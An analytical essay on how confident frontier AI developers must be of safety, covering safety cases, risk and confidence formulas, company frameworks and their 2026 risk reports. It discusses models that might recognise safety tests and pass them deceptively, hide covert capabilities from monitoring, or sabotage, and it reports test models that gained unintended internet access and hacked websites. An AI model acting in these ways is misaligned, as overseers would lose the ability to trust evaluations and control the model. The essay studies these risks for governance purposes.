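# How sure must developers be that frontier AI is safe? Proposed standards from reasonable assurance to quantitative guarantees

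## What a confidence standard has to specify

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Developers usually release these models to very many people, who use them for purposes nobody can list in advance. Researchers and governments worry that a future model could help someone acquire a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could escape human control and cause harm on its own.

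Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but laws and company policies set different thresholds for that scale. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to mean the risk of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Other researchers set the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

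A developer that releases a frontier model accepts some risk on incomplete evidence. A confidence standard sets how sure someone must be that a safety claim is true before a model may be trained, used or released.

### The safety case

Many proposals ask developers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aviation, rail and petrochemicals are among the industries that now use it. Safety cases appealed partly because the older method, checking a design against a list of rules, gave engineers little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe.

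Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example, the objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event. The evidence is test results, reports from outside testers and expert consultations. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and how much the model may improve before the developer must write a new case.

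Feakins and colleagues, from the older field of safety engineering, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most safety cases sketched for frontier AI justify a finished model at release. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and pre-release testing is only one step in the argument.

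### Claim, tolerance and confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk as its working example. A standard based on this claim has to specify several things before anyone can say whether a developer has met it.

A confidence standard has to specify the claim it applies to, including the harm, the unit and the baseline. The unit matters because a chance of harm per year differs from a chance per model or per release decision. Many developers now assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, but they use different baselines, including rivals' models and their own previous ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that if the baseline shifts, every release can appear to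 add little risk while total risk rises unnoticed.

The risk tolerance, written r, is how much risk may remain. For American aircraft, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The required confidence, written c, is how sure one must be that the risk really is no greater than r. Together they give the general form of a confidence standard:

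**P(risk ≤ r | evidence) ≥ c**

Here "risk" is the true probability of the stated harm, which nobody knows exactly, and r is the upper limit on it. The vertical bar means "given", and the evidence is everything in the safety case. The outer P measures how strongly that evidence supports the claim that the risk is below r, and c is the minimum support required.

The formula has a long history in software engineering. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) wrote an expert's belief about a safety system as P(pfd < y) = 1 − x, where pfd is the probability that the system fails when called upon, y is the claimed limit and x is the remaining doubt. Putting one probability inside another can be confusing, and Barrett and colleagues offer the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and whose past predictions of sun have been right 95% of the time. The prediction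 is about the weather, while the 95% describes how far to trust the forecasting.

People who ask for "more assurance" often do not say which quantity they want to improve. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical grade. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) consider two interpretations of what the extra work achieves. It could support a claim of fewer faults and so a lower chance of failure (a smaller r), or it could raise confidence in one fixed claim (a larger c). They favour the second interpretation because it leads to a theory they can calculate with.

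### Why neither number is enough alone

Suppose developer A is 99% sure that its model has less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while developer B is 60% sure that its model's chance is below 1 in 1 million. B's model looks ten thousand times safer if we compare only the risk limits (r), but A has a much stronger case if we compare only how confident each developer is of meeting its limit (c).

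Bloomfield and colleagues combine the two numbers by assuming the worst case consistent with the expert's statement, in which the risk is exactly at the limit if the claim is true and disaster is certain if it is false. The overall chance of disaster is then at most x + y − xy, where x is the doubt and y is the limit. For A, both are 0.01, which gives about 2%. For B, x is 0.4 and y is a millionth, which gives about 40%. By this calculation, A's model is far safer, and B's very low limit has almost no effect on the result.

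The order can reverse, though. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, which is harder to defend, that the expert is certain of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100. A's figure stays at 2%, because 100 times 1 in 100 is still certainty. B's worst case falls to 1 in 10,000, and its overall chance to roughly 1 in 25,000. The ranking therefore depends on how high the risk is if the claim is false, which neither r nor c specifies.

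The worst-case formula also requires very high confidence when the ceiling is low. An engineer who needs the overall chance of failure to stay below 1 in 1,000, and who argues for a limit of 1 in 10,000, must be 99.91% confident that the limit holds. For an overall target of 1 in 100,000, the required confidence rises above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that any real expert would express such confidence, or be believed if they did. British regulators commonly require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A study group on computers in the nuclear industry, which included two of the paper's three authors, recommended that one should also be as confident as reasonably practicable, but regulators had not adopted this principle by 2007.

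### The burden of proof and the judge

The formula does not specify who must produce the evidence or who loses if it is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence gives 70% support to the claim that a model's risk is below r, and the standard requires 95%. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it cannot release the model. If a regulator must instead show with 95% confidence that the risk is above r, the same evidence gives that claim only 30% support, and the release goes ahead.

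Safety cases place the burden of proof on the developer, since a reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues describe a process where the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The same party can hold more than one of these roles. In aviation, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI has no equivalent engineering standard, and Barrett and colleagues note that developers must work out for themselves how much assurance is enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) encourage companies to experiment with risk limits but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them, because the choice trades harm to some people against benefits to others.

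### Words instead of numbers

Most proposals for frontier AI describe r, c or both in words instead of numbers. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are used in place of r but don't specify its value. One company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assigns a model to its critical tier if the company judges that it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. The passage doesn't specify the probability of harm or how certain the company must be of its judgement.

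Standards in older industries also leave gaps, more often in the level of confidence required. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 defines its safety levels by numerical ranges of failure probability. As Bloomfield and colleagues observed, it does not explicitly state how confident an engineer must be that a system belongs in its range, though it requires 70% confidence in some hardware data.

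The reluctance is reasonable because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low ones. A figure can also look more precise than it is. Confidence is especially hard to quantify because small doubts about each part of a safety case add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods for assessing confidence negatively and one positively.

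Standards expressed in words have the advantage of flexibility. A developer can bring whatever evidence suits a new kind of model, and a regulator need not rewrite the rule each time testing methods change. Some also have precedent behind them. Courts have long applied "reasonable" to unfamiliar activities, and ALARP has an established meaning in British safety regulation, where an operator may stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

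Without numbers, outsiders can't compare companies' safety claims. Two companies can both report "high confidence" that risk is "acceptable" while one tolerates a thousand times as much risk as the other. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, after it has built a model, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a middle course. It allows risk estimates in words or numbers and calls for a safety margin to cover errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. The margin partly serves the purpose of c without giving it a numerical value, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave the margin out.

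The argument for using words instead of numbers seems stronger for c than for r. Confidence depends on estimation methods that do not yet work well, whereas a tolerance is a decision that a society can make before it knows how to measure compliance. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies state a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates improve. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) would object to any fixed r. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person takes a risk only for its benefits and refuses even a small one if the same benefit is available more safely.

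### Chance and lack of knowledge

A probability can describe chance in the world, as when a coin lands heads in about half of many tosses, or it can describe how much someone knows. Kaplan and Garrick, who worked on nuclear risk, reserved the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They gave the second a scale by comparing it to drawing a coupon from a well-mixed basket numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who assigns an event a probability of 0.632 is as sure it will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

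They needed the distinction because people kept asking how confident they were in their risk figures, a question that seemed to have no answer if the figures already expressed a degree of confidence. To resolve this, they imagined taking the same course of action many times and counting how often each kind of damage occurred. The resulting frequency is unknown, but an analyst can be, for example, 90% confident that it lies below some value. In the general form above, r limits the frequency and c measures knowledge about it.

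Millions of flights provide much of the data for estimating aircraft risk. Nobody can release the same AI model into a thousand copies of the world and count the failures, and there is no relevant historical record of loss of control over an AI system. Even the "risk" in the formula must therefore come mostly from modelling and judgement, so the formula as a whole reflects what people know much more than it reflects an observed rate.

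This affects what c can mean. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe two versions of "95% confidence". In the classical version, a system worse than the claimed limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests, which presupposes many independent trials of the system. In the Bayesian version, an assessor starts from a prior belief, updates it on the evidence, and ends up 95% sure. For unprecedented catastrophes, assessors can normally use only the Bayesian version, and its result depends on the prior belief and on the assumptions behind the tests. Salako and Zhao show that assuming test results are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

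Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical information must reach the same probability. Experts on frontier AI have different background beliefs and disagree widely about the risks. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important even for ordinary software, where much of the uncertainty also comes from lack of knowledge. The conclusion about whether a frontier AI system is safe enough therefore partly depends on who is chosen to judge it.

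### The proposed standards

- Acceptable risk, high confidence and strong arguments: AI developers, in their own published policies. Anthropic has recommended the "strong argument" standard for the whole industry since February 2026.
- High-confidence safety cases and scientific consensus: groups of AI scientists.
- Reasonable assurance: the mid-2024 drafts of SB 1047, a California bill.
- Reasonable care, the balancing of risks against benefits, and imminent danger: the drafters of later laws and bills.
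- Levels of audit assurance: the auditing profession, whose levels describe confidence in a company's statements.
- Numerical ceilings on the probability of catastrophe: researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
- Proofs or quantified bounds on harm: the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, among them David Dalrymple.

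## What developers promise: acceptable risk, high confidence and strong arguments

A developer framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. The closest thing to a common promise behind these policies is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also agreed to continue developing or deploying a model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation could achieve this.

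In the general form P(risk ≤ r | evidence) ≥ c, each company chooses its own risk threshold r and judges its own assessment, and the commitments do not specify the confidence level c. A company can "assess" that a risk is below its threshold whether it is 55% or 99% sure.

### From acceptable risk to an affirmative case

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before Seoul, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause training or deployment if the safeguards were not ready, whatever competitors were doing.

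Anthropic did not quantify "acceptable" risk. It named capability thresholds and tied them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model below the next threshold needed no new safeguards, so the policy relied heavily on showing that the model was below it. The first version of the policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous one. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not yet predict such a buffer with confidence. It dropped the figure in version 2.0 the same month.

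Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced tests fixed in advance with "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic now had to argue that a model was not dangerous, whereas before it could wait for a specified test to show that it was. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, though "sufficiently far" is no more exact than "acceptable" risk.

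Anthropic also used the term "affirmative case" for the argument it would have to make once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) and explain how it had mitigated them. This is harder than arguing that a model lacks an ability, because the model would have the ability and might have reasons to hide what it was doing.

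Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model anyway, rating the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

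The same difficulty had arisen in biology. When Anthropic (2026) explained why it was rewriting the policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not argue strongly that the risk from a model was either low or high. Under a policy built on thresholds, the company must decide whether a model has crossed one. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it must treat an inconclusive result as a crossing, and add safeguards or wait. This is cautious, but it may require a company to stop for months over a danger that nobody has shown to exist, while its competitors conclude from similar results that their models are below the threshold.

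### The strong argument

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and split Anthropic's policy into two parts. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Its recurring requirement is that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that a stated harm will not happen. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, keeps this structure and sets out four thresholds.

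| What the AI can do | What a developer should strongly argue | What Anthropic says of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | Expects to meet the standard continuously, without a guarantee |
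| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors will not become significantly more likely to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Will extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses |
| Carry out sabotage in settings where people rely heavily on it | AI systems will not sabotage in ways that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe | Expects to meet the standard continuously, without a guarantee |
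| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | No user, company insider or AI system is likely to cause catastrophic harm by means of the model | Lists projects it will carry out, without a guarantee of the resulting level of safety |

For known weapons, the argument has to cover both people who use the model as a product and people who steal its weights (the numbers that make it work). Anthropic expects that a developer will need to restrict the model's behaviour and make a strong case that jailbreaks (inputs written to get around the restrictions) cannot defeat those restrictions reliably and for long. It expects that the developer will also need precautions against opportunistic theft.

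For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends similar measures that hold up against well-funded teams, such as a group with millions of dollars and recently graduated PhDs from leading programmes. Security would probably have to be around the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. In its own plan, however, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as those it already applies to known weapons.

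For sabotage, a developer needs a more extensive argument as the danger grows. While the risk is only plausible, the developer might rely on its models being too weak to do lasting damage unnoticed. As that becomes harder to argue, its case would also draw on code review, limits on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. "Strong" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed value of c, since it can describe both a short argument about a weak model and a very long one about a capable model.

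The threshold for automated research has the heaviest requirements. A developer should argue that even users backed by a leading state, or employees with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive, could not cause catastrophe with the model. It should also argue that its models do not have dangerous goals from training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic asks for "very high evidentiary standards" only at this threshold, in the analysis of threats from the AI systems themselves. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be good at deception, so the analysis would have to consider whether they had manipulated key evidence.

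Passing a safety test is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test and pass it too. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model is safe, and the model then passes a test that every safe model passes. If only one in ten dangerous models would pass, the developer can now be almost 99% sure. If nine in ten would pass because they can recognise the test, the developer can be only about 91% sure. More tests of the same kind add little, since a model that can fool one can probably fool the next. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model could not have influenced.

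Anthropic does not define a "strong" argument. It explains that lists of required controls proved too rigid for future models, and it concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate.

Version 3.4 does not use "high confidence" as a test of whether a model is safe. Where Anthropic asks for "clear evidence" or "strong evidence", the evidence is mostly about its competitors.

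### When the standard binds Anthropic

An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic, in one situation, to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

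In a second situation, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary, but only if it has "strong evidence" about all of them. If a single competitor adopts one better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but does not commit to a delay.

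The automated research threshold can be crossed in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could double in speed, with automation plausibly a major cause, and look likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

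On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based the determination on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment saying it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

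The determination probably does not trigger the promise to delay. That promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic is likely still free to proceed without meeting the recommended standard at the threshold where that standard is highest. For this stage, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' tendencies.

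Earlier evidence shows how hard it is to tell when such a threshold has been crossed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, the answer depends on whether the models are presumed to have crossed it, and the policy does not specify this for the second route.

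Outsiders cannot easily check the answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, but readers must take both the forecast and much of the evidence behind it on trust.

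### How Anthropic words its conclusions

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports are the best place to see what the company counts as a strong argument in practice.

The February *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, so its criticism would stand even if the risk were very low.

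The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on verbal probabilities. Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act or reason without detection. Severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and if it did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic describes the calculation behind these phrases but does not carry it out with numbers. Each part of the risk is the probability of the misalignment, times the expected harm if it occurs, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

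Readers can assign very different numbers to these words. One might take "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that mitigation fails. Multiplying 1% by 20% gives 0.2%. Another might read the same words as 10% and 60%, and multiplying 10% by the remaining 40% gives 4%. Their estimates from the same argument differ by a factor of 20, before they consider how bad the harm would be.

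Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low". It reasoned that the individual claims support "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* sets out and criticises this reasoning claim by claim. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also connects the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

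This combines risk and confidence in a single estimate. Anthropic could have kept the estimate at "very low" and reported less confidence in it. Instead, it raised the estimate, much as the worst-case formula of Bloomfield and colleagues adds doubt about a claimed limit directly to the overall chance of disaster. This is sensible for deciding whether to proceed, but it makes comparisons over time harder, because a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the models became more dangerous or the evidence became weaker.

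The other ratings have the same weakness. According to a commentary also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but held it with noticeably less conviction because the models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Anthropic has described the risk from one of its models as "very low, but higher than for" earlier ones, without stating how much higher.

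Mowshowitz accepts several of the August claims and the final rating of "low", but doubts much of the support for them. The evidence that models lack covert abilities comes from tests, and a model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test. He also rejects the claim that unnoticed, widespread misalignment would probably be mitigated. If Anthropic had missed such misalignment, its understanding of its models would be badly wrong, and he sees little reason to expect safeguards built on that understanding to work.

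Mowshowitz's best evidence concerns detection. Anthropic argues in part that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to think about it often enough for monitoring to catch it at least once. Mowshowitz points out that in one set of tests the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and that Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review that followed events at OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because the models weren't trying to hide as the threat scenario supposes, but if anything this should have made them easier to catch.

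*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict after discovering that its filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months in conversations with contractors, 133 million exchanges in all. The February argument had assumed safeguards that were partly missing, and neither a reader nor an outside reviewer could have discovered this by examining the reasoning. Anthropic found and published the problem itself, but a company with something to lose from a downgrade might not have done so.

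### What other developers promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches "High" capability. At the "Critical" level, this requirement also applies during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

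Google DeepMind uses safety cases in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found the safety case "adequate". When the company announced the framework's third version in September 2025, it said these cases showed how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels".

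The two companies are vague about different things. "Sufficiently minimize" describes how far the risk must fall, so it concerns r, while "adequate" describes the argument, so it is closer to c. Neither company gave a value for r or c, and each decides for itself whether it has met its own test, so a developer could switch from one wording to the other without changing any release decisions.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 places a model in the critical tier if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta stops developing any such model. If a model would significantly help with the scenario but not uniquely enable it, Meta does not release it until it has reduced the risk to a moderate level. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that makes an attack possible might escape the critical tier if another tool also makes that attack possible.

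xAI chose numbers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 on a set of restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. It also set a limit of less than 1 in 2 for dishonest responses on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

These limits are easy to check, and outsiders can repeat the tests, so everyone can see when a company misses one. But they apply to test results, not to the probability of a catastrophe. If a model answers 1 in 20 dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer leads to harm depends on what it contains and what the person can do with it. A numerical standard for refusals may therefore allow more risk than a verbal standard that a company applies strictly.

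### Marginal risk as a standard

Many of these policies allow for the possibility that competitors will be less careful. An absolute standard limits the chance of harm if a company releases its model. A marginal standard limits the difference that the release makes:

**P(harm | release) − P(harm | no release)**

The difference matters because, if attackers can already use an equally capable and poorly protected model, one careful company that withholds its own may reduce the danger very little and forgo the good its model would have done.

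Yet a marginal standard can permit a large risk that nobody is responsible for. Suppose companies A and B offer models that are equally useful to an attacker, and that together they create a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. If A withdraws its model, attackers use B's, and the chance stays near 2%. A's marginal risk is therefore almost zero, and so is B's. Both companies meet even a very strict marginal standard, though they would fail an absolute ceiling of 1%. The danger falls only if both withdraw, and a standard applied to one company at a time gives neither a reason to do so.

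The evidence is also harder to obtain, because a company has to estimate both the risk from its own model and the risk in a world without it. The second estimate depends on competitors' unreleased models and on safeguards the company cannot inspect. The company also has an interest in assuming that those competitors are advanced and careless.

Anthropic attaches conditions to this kind of reasoning. If it judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant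 risk in absolute terms, but none of these conditions limits how much risk it may accept.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar provision. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This prevents OpenAI from dropping to the other developer's level, but it still lets the least careful company influence how much protection everyone else provides.

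Setting the baseline at a fixed date prevents companies from using each new release to justify the next, which is the problem Ziosi and colleagues describe. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist, and its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But that date applies only to whether the model has reached the threshold. The strong argument that follows has no stated baseline, so a company could still measure "significantly more likely" against its competitors' latest models.

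### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations mainly because the total risk depends on several developers, which creates a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

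The argument depends on how much good a leading company does by staying in front. Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which other companies copy good safety practices because they compete for the same employees and customers. He admits a tension, since the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

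Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws the opposite conclusion from that tension. If the safety practices at the "top" are still far too weak, a company loses more than it gains by accelerating the field to spread them, particularly since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is. People who doubt that careful engineering can make the risks very small will value the spread of good practices less and give more weight to the lost time.

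Another argument for the change is that a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. This is easier when the evidence depends more on judgement, and by early 2026 Anthropic was admitting that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Without an automatic pause, a company has less reason to understate what its models can do. The November filing is consistent with this argument, because in it Anthropic declared its most serious threshold met based only on expectations. However, the filing was written for investors, and companies have legal reasons to disclose risks in such documents.

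Critics can reply that it is easy for a company to be honest about risk when it doesn't have to act on what it admits. Mowshowitz writes that he takes the risk thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He would expect a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it was technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about what to release. But he regrets the loss of commitments that hold even when a company has come to think they are mistaken, since a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to think so.

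Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold definition for automated research twice and its definition for novel weapons once. Under the July revision, the research threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down by as much, so that the overall rate stays constant. Anthropic's argument is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The revision narrowed the definition, but the company concluded four months later that it had met the threshold, which suggests that the revision was not a way to avoid that finding.

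Anthropic has since held back or delayed some models, which complicates the objection that it no longer promises to pause. Axios reported that in August the company decided not to release an internal model it called Model 2, though it was not slowing development broadly. In November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

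Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying its products for weeks in a close race, and critics who expected the new policy to mean no pauses at all were wrong. But the delays were voluntary. The policy did not specify when they should begin, and it does not specify what evidence should end them. Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company now continues by default, whereas its 2023 promise required it to wait until it had shown that a model's risks were acceptable.

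That makes it very important who has to be convinced. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should proceed. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so for the August report.

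Now that Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met, its plan calls for at least one expert outside party with no financial interest in the company to review its Risk Reports. The reviewers will see a nearly unredacted version and can publish their disagreements. They cannot stop a release, and the policy does not require Anthropic to change its conclusion if they find the argument weak.

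## What scientists ask for: high-confidence safety cases and scientific consensus

Researchers outside the companies have proposed standards that would require a developer to convince a regulator, a panel of independent experts or the scientific field as a whole that its AI is safe. These standards are also mostly qualitative, so much depends on who judges the evidence and what happens when the judges disagree.

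### The Venice statement

In September 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice for three days at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin among the participants. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, is also among the signatories listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

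IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 8, 2024) calls on governments to demand from developers "a high-confidence safety case prior to deploying models whose capabilities exceed specified thresholds". By this the signatories mean "quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that their system design is safe".

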